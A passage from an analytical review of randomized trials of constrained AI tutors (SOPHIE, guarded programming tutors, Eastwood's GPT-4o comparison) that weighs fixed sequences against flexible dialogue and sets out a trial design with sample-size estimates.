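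Among students with the gate, those who also had the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the later question that matched the first exercise. The tutor made essentially no difference on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised. The three-point gain is only borderline significant, but it is about as large as the benefit of having practised the topic at all. Because this comparison covers only students with the gate, a developer who wants to know what the gate added to the AI would have to compare the two groups that had the tutor.

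In the GPT Tutor trial, students sent GPT Tutor more messages than GPT Base, a gap that grew over the four sessions, and spent 13% more time with it. This counts against the suggestion by Oreopoulos and colleagues that GPT Tutor may have produced no gain because students lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them answers.

### SOPHIE: a schema and a model together

The best example of a trial with real code around the model comes from medical training. In *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested SOPHIE, an animated patient with incurable lung cancer. Clinicians and students talk to her to practise showing empathy, explaining a prognosis clearly and involving the patient in decisions. As a practice patient, SOPHIE has no answers to withhold, but the program still has to keep the conversation on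 its subject.

The same group had already built a version without a language model and a version that relied on one entirely. The first used schemas, stored patterns for how parts of a conversation should go. It was easy to control, but its replies sounded scripted and lacked variety. The second sounded more natural but tended to go off topic, particularly with older models such as GPT-3.5.

SOPHIE combines schemas with a language model, GPT-3.5. The schemas, which draw on real conversations between clinicians and patients, set the goals for each part of the lesson and track its progress. When the learner's words match a schema, the code produces an outline of the reply and an emotion for the simulated patient to show, and GPT-3.5 writes the reply from the outline. When nothing matches, GPT-3.5 replies without an outline. Control is loosest when a learner does something the developers didn't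 expect, which is also when a model is most likely to drift.

The trial ran from June to December 2024 with 51 people, a mix of health-care students and working clinicians. Everyone first talked with an actor playing a patient. Then 26 people spent 30 minutes with SOPHIE, which gave them feedback after each of its three parts, and 25 spent the same time reading about the same skills. Everyone talked with an actor again the same day. The actor and four other raters scored each conversation. The four didn't know who had used SOPHIE or which conversation came first.

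| Overall score, from 0 to 1 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPHIE | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Reading | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

The SOPHIE group improved by 0.09 more than the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.14. Its members also reported more confidence in their skills, at 4.31 out of 5 against 3.83. But the two groups ended with almost the same score, and most of the difference in improvement comes from the SOPHIE group's lower starting score. People who happen to do badly on a first attempt tend to do better on the next one anyway, so the true benefit may be smaller.

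The trial also can't show what the schemas contributed, because the readers had no practice conversation and no feedback, and either difference could explain the result. A group that practised with GPT-3.5 alone and received the same feedback would have isolated the schemas' effect. Participants rated the feedback 4.7 out of 5 but the patient's realism only 3.4. Some complained of robotic phrases such as "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions", so the conversation still felt somewhat scripted even with a model added.

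Adak and colleagues cite a trial of Ruffle&Riley, a tutor in which two AI characters follow an editable script. The tutor held learners' interest better than reading did, but learners didn't learn significantly more in the short term.

### Trials that test the whole package

Kestin and colleagues (2025) report a clearer success in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*. They compared an AI tutor, designed around research on teaching, with an active-learning class in a university physics course. According to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students with the tutor learned more in less time and felt more engaged and motivated.

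This is a demanding comparison because the other students had a well-regarded form of teaching, not just a textbook. But it does not isolate the effect of any sequence the tutor followed, because an AI tutor differs from a class in many other ways, such as letting each student work at their own pace and ask questions at any time. Measuring how much the order mattered would require comparing the tutor with a version that used the same materials in no fixed order.

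The overall gain in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also can't be credited to withholding answers. The trial's tutors ranged from one that withheld the final answers to practice problems to one that revealed worked answers on request.

### When learners go round the guards

Constraints can help only learners who keep using the tutor. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied what students did when they could remove the constraints. Their programming tutor explained ideas without writing code, but students could lift that limit without penalty by pressing a "See Solution" button.

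Of 885 students, half pressed the button for at least one of three tasks, and 14% pressed it for all three. Those who pressed it for all three averaged 66 on the course's supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never did. Students in the lowest quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the highest quarter to press it for all three tasks. Students who were already struggling had more reason to press the button, so the lower scores don't show that it harmed anyone.

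Some students used the button because they were stuck, and others because they were short of time or wanted to compare the solution with their own finished work. One student asked the teachers not to "give us the option to be lazy". Many of those who did not use it said they wanted to work the problem out themselves, and a few thought that using it would be cheating.

The design probably made the guarded tutor less attractive than it could have been. The tutor never received the problem description, because the researchers wanted students to practise explaining what they needed. The button that lifted the limit also sent the model this description. Some students may therefore have pressed it to get a tutor that knew what they were working on, and received the solution as well.

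In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) tested four GPT-4o tutors with 132 students on a Python course. All four withheld complete solutions. Two could only ask guiding questions, while the other two gave short, direct explanations. One tutor of each kind could see the problem and the student's code.

| | Questions, sees the work | Questions, chat only | Explanations, sees the work | Explanations, chat only |
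|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me finish, out of 5 | 3.53 | 4.12 | 4.27 | 4.16 |
| Messages per problem | 5.1 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Fully explained a bug afterwards | 48% | 50% | 67% | 61% |

The tutor that had access to students' work but only asked questions got the lowest rating for helping students finish. One user called it "super rigid". Seven of its 30 students (23%) turned to another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. The differences in chatbot use and in understanding could be due to chance. The question about the bug also came straight after the tasks, but none of these results suggest that the extra questioning helped.

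The figures may understate how many students leave, because the analysis excluded anyone who never used the assigned tutor or didn't finish the study. In ordinary lessons, some learners won't start a conversation. Adak and colleagues cite a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in which long-term access did not automatically lead to much real tutoring.

The complaints fit the feedback on CoMeT, which frustrated learners more than an unrestricted assistant did, and on StratL, which pupils rated less helpful than a plain prompt. Dislike doesn't prove that a lesson was bad, since students in the Turkish trial misjudged their own learning. But dislike becomes a problem for learning when it leads students to switch to a tool with no guards.

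### Fixed sequence or flexible dialogue

The argument for a fixed sequence is that learners often misjudge the help they need. Most students with GPT Base asked for answers and didn't realise how this harmed their learning. The students who took every solution from Kapoor and colleagues' tutor tended to be those with the most left to learn. If a tutor lets learners decide what to skip, those who most need the steps may skip the most. A fixed order also lets a teacher know which steps every learner has attempted.

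Supporters of flexible dialogue can reply that a student who asks for the solution may want to copy it, check finished work or reason backwards from it. A rule that treats all three alike will sometimes refuse help that would have taught the student something. The Taipei trial also suggests that a single order of problems suits some learners badly. That result supports adapting the lesson but not leaving the adaptation to the model, because separate code chose the problems in the trial.

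Much of the rigidity that learners complain about comes from tutors repeating the same move, which a state machine doesn't require. Eastwood and colleagues' question-only tutors had no state machine, just a prompt telling them to ask questions on every turn, however stuck the student was. A wrapper with a hint ladder could move from a question to an explanation after two failed tries and still require an unaided answer before the next step.

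The evidence therefore favours letting learners take different routes while holding them to strict requirements about what they must show. That evidence is thin, because no trial described here compares learners' results on a later test after using strict and flexible versions of the same wrapper.

### A trial that would isolate the wrapper

A decisive trial would give two groups the same model, problems and stored solutions. One group would use the wrapper, and the other would use a prompt-only tutor with all the wrapper's rules written out as carefully as possible, since beating a careless prompt would prove little. A third group without AI would show whether either tutor beats ordinary practice.

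Both tutors should have the same amount of lesson time. Gates and questions slow learners down, so giving the wrapper group longer would mix the effect of the rules with the effect of extra practice. A fourth group could use a tutor that gives the model the wrapper's checklist but doesn't enforce it, which would separate the benefit of keeping an accurate record from the benefit of enforcing the rules.

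The main result should come from a test taken without the tutor, at least a week later. For Dana, it might include 1/3 + 1/4 again, a new sum such as 2/5 + 1/6, and a question that asks why 2/7 can't be right. The markers shouldn't know which tutor she had. The analysis should include everyone the researchers assigned to a group, even those who gave up or used another chatbot, because a wrapper might drive learners away.

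The researchers also need to count leaks and premature advances in both groups. Without those counts, they couldn't tell why the test scores did or didn't differ.

| Failures with the wrapper | Later test scores | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Higher | Enforcing the rules helped |
| Fewer | The same | The tutor followed the rules better, but that didn't improve learning |
| Fewer | Lower | The rules, or the way the code applied them, got in the way |
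| About as many | The same | The model already followed the prompt, so the trial barely tested enforcement |

The last row describes a real possibility with late-2026 models. A trial could also include a cheaper model, since a wrapper that lets a school use one safely would be useful even if it added nothing to the best model.

Such a trial has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

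n = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect as large as the one in Taipei, 0.15 standard deviations, would take about 700 learners in each group. If researchers assign whole classes, the correction for similar results within a class also applies. With 25 learners in a class and a ρ of 0.1, it raises the number by a factor of 3.4, to nearly 2,400 per group. A good pretest would reduce the number needed.

A teacher who splits a class of thirty in half could reliably detect only a difference of at least about one standard deviation, far more than a wrapper is likely to add to a good prompt. The teacher can still see whether learners get stuck, leave or receive answers too early, and a short test the following week can reveal a serious problem.
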